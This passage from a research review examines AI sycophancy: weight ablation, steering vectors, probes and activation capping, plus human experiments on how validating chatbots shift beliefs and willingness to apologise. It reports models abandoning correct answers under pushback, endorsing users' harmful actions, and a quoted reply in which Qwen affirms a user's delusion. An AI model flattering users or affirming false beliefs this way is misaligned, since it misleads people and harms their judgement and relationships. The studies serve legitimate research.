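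The loss is higher when the model is less likely to give the sycophantic answer, so removing a weight with a large positive score should make that answer less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one in every ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user prompts, Llama gave in 37.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.4, and Qwen 29.4 per cent, down from 51.3. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' general abilities changed little, including their ability to learn a new labelling scheme from examples in the prompt. But the models responded less to reliable sources that corrected their mistakes, although the researchers had used no such cases to choose the weights. The table gives the average shift towards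 the answer that the user or source asserted, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the influence of good corrections by 53 per cent and that of users' false claims by 35 per cent. In Qwen, the reductions were 25 and 42 per cent respectively. The ratio varies enough between the models that a better-targeted intervention might preserve more of the influence of good corrections.

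The researchers also selected 1,000 weights using only cases in which a model had followed a reliable source. About a third of these weights were also in the sycophancy set. That overlap is substantial, but well below the 70 to 85 per cent found when the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples.

If agreeing with a user is ordinary use of context, the model may have no separate validation mechanism. Researchers who alter M, the internal mechanism in P(B | do(M)), would then also change how the model responds to other context. It might ignore a user's accurate correction or a document the user had pasted in. If users then became less certain of a false belief, the researchers couldn't tell whether less validation or less responsiveness to context had caused the change.

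Chen and colleagues found that ablating the opinion heads hardly reduced accuracy, but they measured accuracy on plain prompts, which contain nothing to update on. Their result therefore doesn't establish that deference to a user's opinion can be cleanly separated from the ability to accept a valid correction. A direct test would be to ablate the heads and, when the model answers wrongly, give it a correction from a textbook or a well-informed user. If the model still accepted the correction, the heads would be specific to unsupported opinions; otherwise, they would be part of the general capacity that Shapira and colleagues describe.

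Their account also suggests how the loop between user and chatbot could raise the user's confidence without any intent to flatter. The model treats the user's opinion as evidence and moves towards it. The user then commits the correlation neglect described earlier by treating the reply as independent evidence for her opinion, even though that opinion shaped the reply.

It may not extend to every kind of validation, though. Removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on validation in personal matters. In Llama, a combined measure of social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. Different internal mechanisms may therefore lead a model to agree with users on factual questions and on personal matters.

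### Whether it matters who is addressed

In *No Matter Who You Are*, another October 2026 paper, Sun, Jun and colleagues start from the fact that assistants reply to someone, whereas a model fresh from its first stage of training only continues a text. They call this quality of being directed at a person "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. They suspected that models become sycophantic because later training teaches them, at the same time, to recognise an addressee and to satisfy that addressee.

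The researchers studied Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after training as an assistant, and varied three cues: the formatting that marks a message as a user's turn, whether the instruction was to respond to what someone had said or to continue a text, and whether an opinion belonged to "I" or to "my friend". For each cue, they compared the models' internal states using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into a small number of active features. They picked the features that differed most and confirmed that removing them generally made the models worse at working out whom a speaker in a group chat was addressing.

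Adding these features to the residual stream as steering vectors changed sycophancy in the intended direction in 58 of 60 tests on the Gemma assistant and 54 of 60 on the Llama assistant. In the versions without assistant training, it did so in none of 32 tests for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. Adding random features at the same strength had no such effect.

The instruction cue had the largest effects. In the Gemma assistant, strengthening it raised the rate at which the model abandoned right answers under pushback from 75.5 to 85.1 per cent. It had a greater effect on replies to people who had asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly and been judged in the wrong. The model already validated these people 50 percentage points more often than human respondents did, and strengthening the cue widened the gap to 81 points. So these features, unlike the 1,000 weights, influenced both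 factual and social sycophancy. But a feature that makes a reply more conversational may also make it warmer, regardless of the addressee's role. Strengthening the cue also lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU by almost 5 percentage points, close to the largest drop the researchers allowed.

Sun and colleagues then trained two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to converse with "John" instead of the usual "user". Both models were about as sycophantic towards five other names as towards John. When the larger model had answered correctly, it gave in to pushback from John 55 per cent of the time and from the others 54 per cent of the time. Every condition had an addressee, so this experiment can't show that having one causes sycophancy; the evidence for that comes from the steering.

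The result is compatible with the private-grader test, in which the models still replied to someone when the user couldn't read the answer. A model might respond to being in a conversation without distinguishing between the people it could be talking to.

### From a letter to a reply

All the models whose internals these four papers examined had at most about 9 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, but without examining their internals, so the results don't show whether those models have opinion heads. The questions also had right answers, except in the social tests, and most prompts had one or two turns. When someone asks a chatbot whether their partner was unfair, there is no correct option to choose, and their opinion may emerge over an hour of conversation, during which the model's behaviour can drift.

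Chen and colleagues traced how the model chose a single token, a multiple-choice letter, after an opening they had written for it. A full reply involves hundreds of choices, including which facts to mention. In the simulations, the selection of facts could mislead a user even when every fact was true, and tracing a single letter can't show how a model makes that selection.

None of the four groups measured changes in people's beliefs. To include the opinion heads in the formula, researchers would need to ablate them while a model writes whole replies to personal messages, then show people the altered and unaltered replies.

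## Inside the model: whether validation can be isolated and adjusted

To test an internal mechanism on people, researchers have to change how much a model validates its users without changing its replies in other ways. If the replies also become shorter, colder or less accurate, any of those differences could explain a change in belief. Researchers usually use steering vectors for this, but the evidence on their precision is mixed.

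### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average internal states with and without a behaviour, so it can be only as specific to that behaviour as the examples used to compute it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built their vectors from 450 questions in which a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two options. Each example had two versions that were identical except for the last token, which was the letter of the user's favoured option in one version and the letter of the other option in the second. The vectors could increase or decrease sycophancy.

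A vector captures everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose a model's state were two numbers, one for agreement and one for warmth, and that it averaged (3, 2) on sycophantic examples and (1, 1) on the others. The vector would be the difference, (2, 1), and adding it would make replies warmer as well as more agreeable. Matching the examples closely reduces this problem. But a vector built from choices between two letters may miss the tone and selection of facts in a real conversation, because those choices involve little of either.

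### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors for three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the claim is true. The claims were about simple arithmetic and facts such as which country a city is in.

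The researchers compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, although it rose moderately again from layer 30. The vector for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. So the model's internal states differ between the two kinds of agreement, even when the replies look alike.

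Steering along each vector mostly changed the behaviour it was built for. The table gives the average change in that behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two.

| Vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6, 1.0 | 10.4, 1.5 | 7.1, 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7, 0.4 | 4.1, 0.2 | 7.6, 2.2 |
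| Sycophantic praise | 9.3, 0.4 | 3.9, 0.0 | 38.8, 7.9 |

For the two kinds of agreement, these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so before steering, the model accepted almost every true claim and almost no false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A vector that made the model agree with everything would also have raised sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed near its ceiling. A vector that made it disagree with everything would have lowered genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

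A harder test, using questions about popular misconceptions, left more room for steering to change the model's behaviour, because Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8 per cent of its replies before steering. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour at least 4.5 times as much as it changed either of the other two. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours from the vector.

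Because praise can be separated from agreement, experiments with people could vary how much a chatbot flatters its users while holding constant how often it accepts their claims, and find out which of the two changes beliefs. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study emotional validation, which is probably more relevant when someone describes a quarrel with a partner.

Other divisions vary between models. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions share a representation in Gemma but have distinct ones in Llama. Steering with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy to 9 per cent for facts and 7 per cent for opinions, compared with 11 and 14 per cent for a single combined vector.

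A vector may also be better at adding a behaviour than at removing it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Adding the matching directions to a neutral run reproduced 86, 98 and 40 per cent of the change in behaviour, respectively. But removing the same directions from a sycophantic run altered the output by less than 7 per cent, which suggests that the model can produce the same behaviour in other ways. Researchers may therefore find it easier to compare an ordinary chatbot with a more validating one than with a less validating one.

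### When justified agreement falls too

A vector that reduces sycophancy should not reduce justified agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B in separate conversations. For example, the user said in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. Another topic was whether the Earth is flat or round. The prompt asked the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation.

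On seven topics, most of them matters of taste, the model agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time. On settled scientific facts, it nearly always rejected the false statement and usually accepted the true one. Buchan then steered the model using the difference between its average states when it disagreed and when it agreed.

Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics started at 93 per cent and fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with true statements that had a similar starting rate fell by only 14 per cent. Agreement with all the true scientific statements, including some that the model had accepted less often, fell by 20 per cent. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. A test that used only the false versions of these claims would have missed this change, because the model already rejected them.

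Buchan also found that the model's internal states for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely separate regions, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. Researchers could therefore tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the model's internal states, but couldn't use this vector to adjust one without affecting the other.

The choice of examples may explain why Buchan's vector was less selective than those of Vennemeyer and colleagues. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so the vector probably carries a general tendency to disagree. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including justified agreement. Running Buchan's test on a vector built their way, in the same model, would show whether better examples solve the problem. If they don't, steering would face the same trade-off that Shapira and colleagues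 found with removing weights, which reduced both deference to users and responsiveness to good corrections.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Where researchers add the vector also affects the result. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had a user respond to a model's answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". They trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that didn't, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

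| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering the feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the attention heads worked clearly better than the other methods, though the gain in Gemma was modest. The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended unusually strongly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own apology. Like the opinion heads described earlier, they carry information from a particular part of the conversation to the position where the model generates its answer. The residual stream mixes that information with everything else, which may be why steering it is less effective.

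The steered replies often kept their validating tone. When a user doubted its answer about whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans or to Stegosaurus, a steered model replied "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and then repeated the right answer, humans. This intervention would suit an experiment on the effects of accurate and inaccurate answers, but a user might feel equally validated by both.

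Another possible reason for the weak results is that the residual stream contains little usable information about whether a model will give in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for such information in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B at the last position before the second answer. After pushback, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42 and 43 per cent of cases, respectively.

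The researchers scored each candidate vector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the vector than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the score was 0.81. But each internal state in Qwen has 1,536 numbers, and with so few cases a vector can separate almost any two groups, even arbitrary ones. The researchers therefore applied four safeguards.

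1. They tested each vector on questions that had played no part in building it. Several cases shared a question, so they held out whole questions at a time.
2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, to see what score meaningless labels would produce.
3. They ran the same analysis on a property that was certainly present, namely whether the prompt contained any pushback.
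4. They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance.

The pilot's score fell to 0.53 on held-out questions. In the full study, the best vector in Qwen scored 0.582, barely above 0.574, the highest score that shuffled labels could plausibly reach. The best vector in Llama scored 0.548, below the equivalent threshold of 0.581. The vector for the presence of pushback scored 1.000 in both models, so the method could detect a strong signal. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to try altering the models' behaviour only if a vector passed, so they did not attempt this.

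Their result covers two very small models, one position in the text and one kind of vector. Still, it contrasts sharply with that of Genadi and colleagues, whose probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in Gemma's residual stream. Part of the gap may come from timing, because Genadi and colleagues' examples included the second answer. Sycophantic answers tended to open with an apology, so the probes may have detected the wording of an answer that was already sycophantic.

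### Steering towards a sceptic

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait or a role. To build one for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers have a model generate the contrasting examples, some showing the trait and some not. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether vectors for general roles would work as well as one built specifically for sycophancy. They took the role vectors from the library that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) published with *The Assistant Axis*.

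The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion. Before steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side 59.7 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84 per cent. Kelkar and colleagues measured how much each vector changed the log-odds of that choice. On average, the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors reduced the log-odds 68 per cent as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen. The researchers still needed data on sycophancy to choose the steering strength.

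The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Two different changes to a model can therefore lower the same sycophancy score, and the score doesn't show whether they act through the same later computation. If people's beliefs changed less after talking to a sceptical chatbot, the cause might be its general manner, its weaker tendency to agree, or both. In one example, the Skeptic vector made Gemma write "I must respectfully disagree" but did not change which option it chose.

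The sceptical roles did not obviously make the model contrarian about facts. Qwen gave the right answer on all 16 true and false claims when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector, in a small check graded by an AI system. But a role's name did not reliably predict its vector's effect. Steering towards roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. The Scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards the role, but in Qwen when they steered away from it.

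### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built their library to study a broader property, which is how closely a model keeps to its usual character. Training teaches a model to play a helpful assistant, but it can still play other characters. The researchers chose 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. They had three models answer 240 questions under every prompt, then averaged the internal states over the replies in which a model had adopted the role. They also recorded replies in the models' normal character. The Assistant Axis is then:

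axis = average state as the normal assistant − average state across the other roles

A model's position on this axis shows how assistant-like its current state is. Lu and colleagues tested whether the position changes during a conversation by running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The researchers call this movement persona drift.

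The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend heavily on the user's current message. In a real conversation, a user who becomes more convinced may write messages that push the model further from its usual character. That would be the third link of the loop, in which the user's belief shapes their next message, and that message would in turn affect the model's internals.

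In one conversation, a user told Qwen 3 32B that it seemed to be conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept objecting, it moved steadily down the axis. When the user then mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the model's position, a method they call activation capping:

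h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal state at a layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and returns the model to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes the internal state only when the model falls below the floor. The researchers set the floor at about the average position of the normal assistant and applied capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

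Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that asked the models to adopt dangerous personas. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

This is causal evidence that the model's position on the axis affects whether it affirms a delusion, but it comes from a selected case. The replay also kept the original user messages unchanged, although a real person who received a cautious reply might have argued harder, changed the subject or left.

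Capping also does not isolate validation, because it preserves the assistant's entire character, which already agrees with users too readily. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy by steering models away from the normal assistant and towards a sceptic, whereas Lu and colleagues stopped Qwen from affirming a delusion by keeping it close to the normal assistant. Everyday agreement may be part of the assistant's character, while affirming delusions becomes more likely when a model departs from that character. If so, a capped chatbot could still validate users as often as usual.

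Coding may not keep a model in its usual persona indefinitely either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and reports that their personas drifted, to varying degrees, in long coding sessions. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. This requires no access to model internals, so researchers could try it on commercial chatbots.

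### Checks before a vector reaches people

A test of specificity needs starting rates that can rise or fall. It should cover true claims, valid corrections and praise as well as the false claims that the vector targets. Human raters could also compare steered and unsteered replies for warmth and obsequiousness, which automatic measures of agreement may miss. Automatic grading also needs checking. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching replies for the right answer underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often the models gave in, because a model often mentions the right answer while abandoning it.

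Researchers can steer a model only so strongly before its replies stop making sense. In Buchan's study, at least 88 per cent of replies remained valid up to a strength of 2, but fewer than 68 per cent did at a strength of 4. Qwen fell into repetitive loops when Kelkar and colleagues steered it strongly with their Pacifist vector. An incoherent model may score as less sycophantic only because its replies no longer make sense. Readers may also find a steered reply strange well before it becomes incoherent, so people should judge samples at the strength the trial will use.

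Steering with a random vector of the same size shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In Genadi and colleagues' Llama results, random vectors in the attention heads account for 9 points of the 26.7-point improvement. Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors had little effect on Gemma but reduced sycophancy in Qwen by a variable amount, and the effects of the three sceptical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Buchan's result holds up better, because the gap between sycophantic and factual topics was 74.6 points with the real vector and 7.3 with a random one. A trial with people could include a group that talks to a randomly steered chatbot, which would separate the effect of less validation from the effect of slightly odd text.

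Researchers also need to test the vector in conversations like those in the trial. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which studied whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers, found that a vector's effect in a new setting depended on how steerable that setting was. Knowing the setting in which the vector was built barely helped predict its effect. If the same is true of sycophancy, success on quiz questions is weak evidence that a vector will work in an hour of emotional conversation.

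Side effects can also depend on the prompt. When Buchan replaced the friendly prompt with a neutral one, the model endorsed only 5 per cent of the opinions it had previously gone along with. The vector had little sycophancy left to remove, but it still cut agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent.

There is little evidence on longer exchanges. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B in conversations of up to five turns, in which users kept pressing a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times it reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. For a trial that lasts weeks, such as the later one that used a relationship-seeking vector, researchers would need to steer throughout long conversations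 and repeat the other three checks at both early and late turns. Simulated users who respond to each reply would make a better test than a replayed script.

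## Short experiments: which parts of a reply move beliefs

A steering vector helps explain belief change only if it alters a part of the reply that affects people. A validating reply may praise the user, declare the user right, list facts on the user's side or leave out facts on the other side. Several groups have varied these elements in experiments where people talk to a chatbot for a few minutes or read a single reply. They control the replies mostly through the system prompt, written instructions to the model that the user doesn't see, and don't change the model's internals.

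### Facts and validation in political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 participants. People rated their agreement with a political position and their certainty about it, discussed it briefly with a chatbot, and gave both ratings again. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

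The first experiment, with 1,083 participants, was about gun control and used GPT-4o. One chatbot was told to affirm the participant's perspective, another to question it and suggest alternatives, and a third had no special instructions. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants, repeated the design with GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots lowered both on average. According to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes, and the specially instructed ones shifted them only sometimes.

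Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both were instructed to be one-sided. In terms of the Bayesian models, people seem to discount a reply less when it agrees with them. The validating chatbots also inflated participants' views of their own intelligence, empathy and other traits.

The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test which part of a chatbot's replies affected how extreme and certain people's beliefs were. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that the researchers made two versions of each type of chatbot. One supplied facts about the topic, while the other only validated or disagreed. This effect came mainly from the one-sided facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

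This fits the simulations, in which a chatbot that told only the truth could mislead by choosing what to mention, and the number puzzle, in which confirming examples raised confidence. It also suggests that changing the praise vector that Vennemeyer and colleagues isolated would probably affect how much people like a chatbot more than how certain they become. To change certainty about politics, researchers would need to control which facts the model selects, and the vectors for agreement, praise and scepticism described earlier don't target that choice.

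Validation could still change beliefs indirectly. Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them, so people who enjoy these chatbots might return and hear more one-sided facts, an effect that an experiment with one brief conversation can't measure.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) applied the logic of ablation to a conversation. They wanted to explain a result from their 2024 study, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, and the effect persisted two months later. The cause might have been the facts the AI presented, its apparent neutrality, its patience, the length of its replies or the way the researchers measured belief.

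The new experiments had 2,193 participants. Each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, and a language model condensed their description into one statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, talked to the AI and rated it again. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. In Study 1, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the procedure.

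| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; the AI argued with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
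| Abstracted summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
| Belief first | Took the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version differed credibly from the baseline. Belief fell 7.2 points less with that version than with the baseline, after adjustment for starting beliefs (plausible range 2.8 to 11.4).

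The researchers then had a language model score the AI's first message in each conversation for persuasive strategies, including rapport and evidence. In the just-the-facts version, evidence was about the same as in the baseline and belief fell as much as before, even though rapport was 1.42 standard deviations lower. In the no-facts version, evidence was 1.90 standard deviations below the baseline and belief fell only about a third as much, even though rapport matched the baseline.

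However, the ablation did more than remove evidence, because the AI told more stories and made more appeals to empathy instead. In 91 per cent of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. If some participants found this manipulative, the stories and appeals caused part of the loss of persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues accept that their prompt removed several properties at once, including specific claims and citations.

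The other ingredients may also have contributed. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. The researchers removed ingredients one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether one compensates for another, as redundant components in a model sometimes do. For example, a patient manner might add little unless the facts are weak.

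Study 2 used GPT-5.2 and 903 participants to test whether a conversation was necessary to lower belief. In the baseline group, which had a full conversation, average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell 1.4 points in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points and had an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1 per cent ended below it after a conversation, 16.8 per cent after a single message and 1.5 per cent in the control group.

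One reply produces most of this kind of belief change. This matters for combined studies because experimenters can generate a single reply from an altered model far more easily than they can keep the model coherent through a long exchange.

In a statistical analysis of Study 1, each additional standard deviation of evidence in the AI's first message was also associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, while rapport had an association close to zero. These associations are correlational, an objection Spencer and colleagues would raise, but the researchers also ran an experiment that removed evidence by random assignment, and its results were consistent with the analysis.

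The effect is larger when people trust the source more. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added 2.1 points to the fall in belief, but belief still fell by about 10.7 points among people with low trust. Suspicion of political bias may reduce persuasion more than low trust does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that its stronger treatment lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and made them less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

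### Verdicts on personal quarrels

A chatbot can tell a user new political facts, but in a personal quarrel the user usually knows more about what happened than the chatbot does, so the reply mostly adds a judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often models judge in the user's favour.

The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight ones. It measured how often they endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected it. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions. On ordinary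 requests for advice, they endorsed users' actions 48 per cent more than humans did.

The paper's headline finding is that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than humans do. This is presumably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The rate was zero because the researchers selected posts where the forum had not sided with the poster. A model that applied different moral standards from the forum's would therefore also appear sycophantic. The measure also ignores replies that take no clear side, and the median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

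Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects of such endorsements. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read one reply, which either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows the average rating after affirming replies minus the average after critical ones.

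| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers also asked participants to write a letter to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters written after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent of those written after affirming ones.

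Given the same verdict, whether the reply was warm and informal or machine-like had no significant effect on either rating. Labelling the adviser as human made no significant difference to these ratings either, although participants trusted the supposed human more. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

In the third experiment of Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, validation without facts had little influence on attitudes. Validation meant different things in the two studies. Few people would treat a chatbot's approval as evidence about abortion policy, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend fairly wants an outside opinion, so the verdict itself may count as evidence. The affirming replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The study did not vary this separately,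 so the verdict, the omission or both could have caused the effect.

The comparison is a more serious problem. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the other model had instructions to be critical but polite. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live study, the reported percentages imply average ratings of about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. We don't know how people would have rated themselves without any chat, so we can't tell how much approval raised the ratings and how much criticism lowered them. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, criticism caused the entire difference. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that validation made anyone surer than before.

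The smaller effect in the live study is also a reason for caution about imagined conflicts. People may defend their own history more firmly than a stranger's. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also explain that they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that beliefs could move.

### When conversation brings people together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Each participant made ten of the 30 decisions, which ranged from sharing three dollars with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot moderated choices, as described earlier. The other chatbot had instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning,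 which raised the share of its considerations that favoured the leaning from 62 to 77 per cent. This second chatbot's effect on polarisation was −0.03 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 6 of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted both that ordinary chats would moderate choices and that sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

Setting these results beside those on political attitudes shows where the disagreement lies.

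| Chatbot, compared with a control group | Political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Choices (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No effect | Moved closer together |
| Told to validate | More extreme and more certain | No significant change |

In both studies, making a chatbot more validating pushed people towards the side they already favoured. The studies found different effects from an ordinary conversation, so they also differ on where people's views end up after talking to the more validating chatbot.

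The most plausible reason, as suggested earlier, is that the chatbot raised considerations people had neglected. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had learned about each decision only minutes earlier, whereas most adults have heard arguments about gun control for years. Conversations with the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that people learned something. Moderation was stronger among participants who had initially misunderstood the task (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among the others), although this difference could be due to chance.

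Broad categories of task don't explain the conflict. The researchers found no significant differences between moral and non-moral decisions, or between objective and subjective ones, and the estimated effect was toward moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks. But none of the decisions concerned a participant's own quarrel, and many carried a payment that depended on the choice, which gives people a reason to welcome an objection they might resent in an argument about their marriage.

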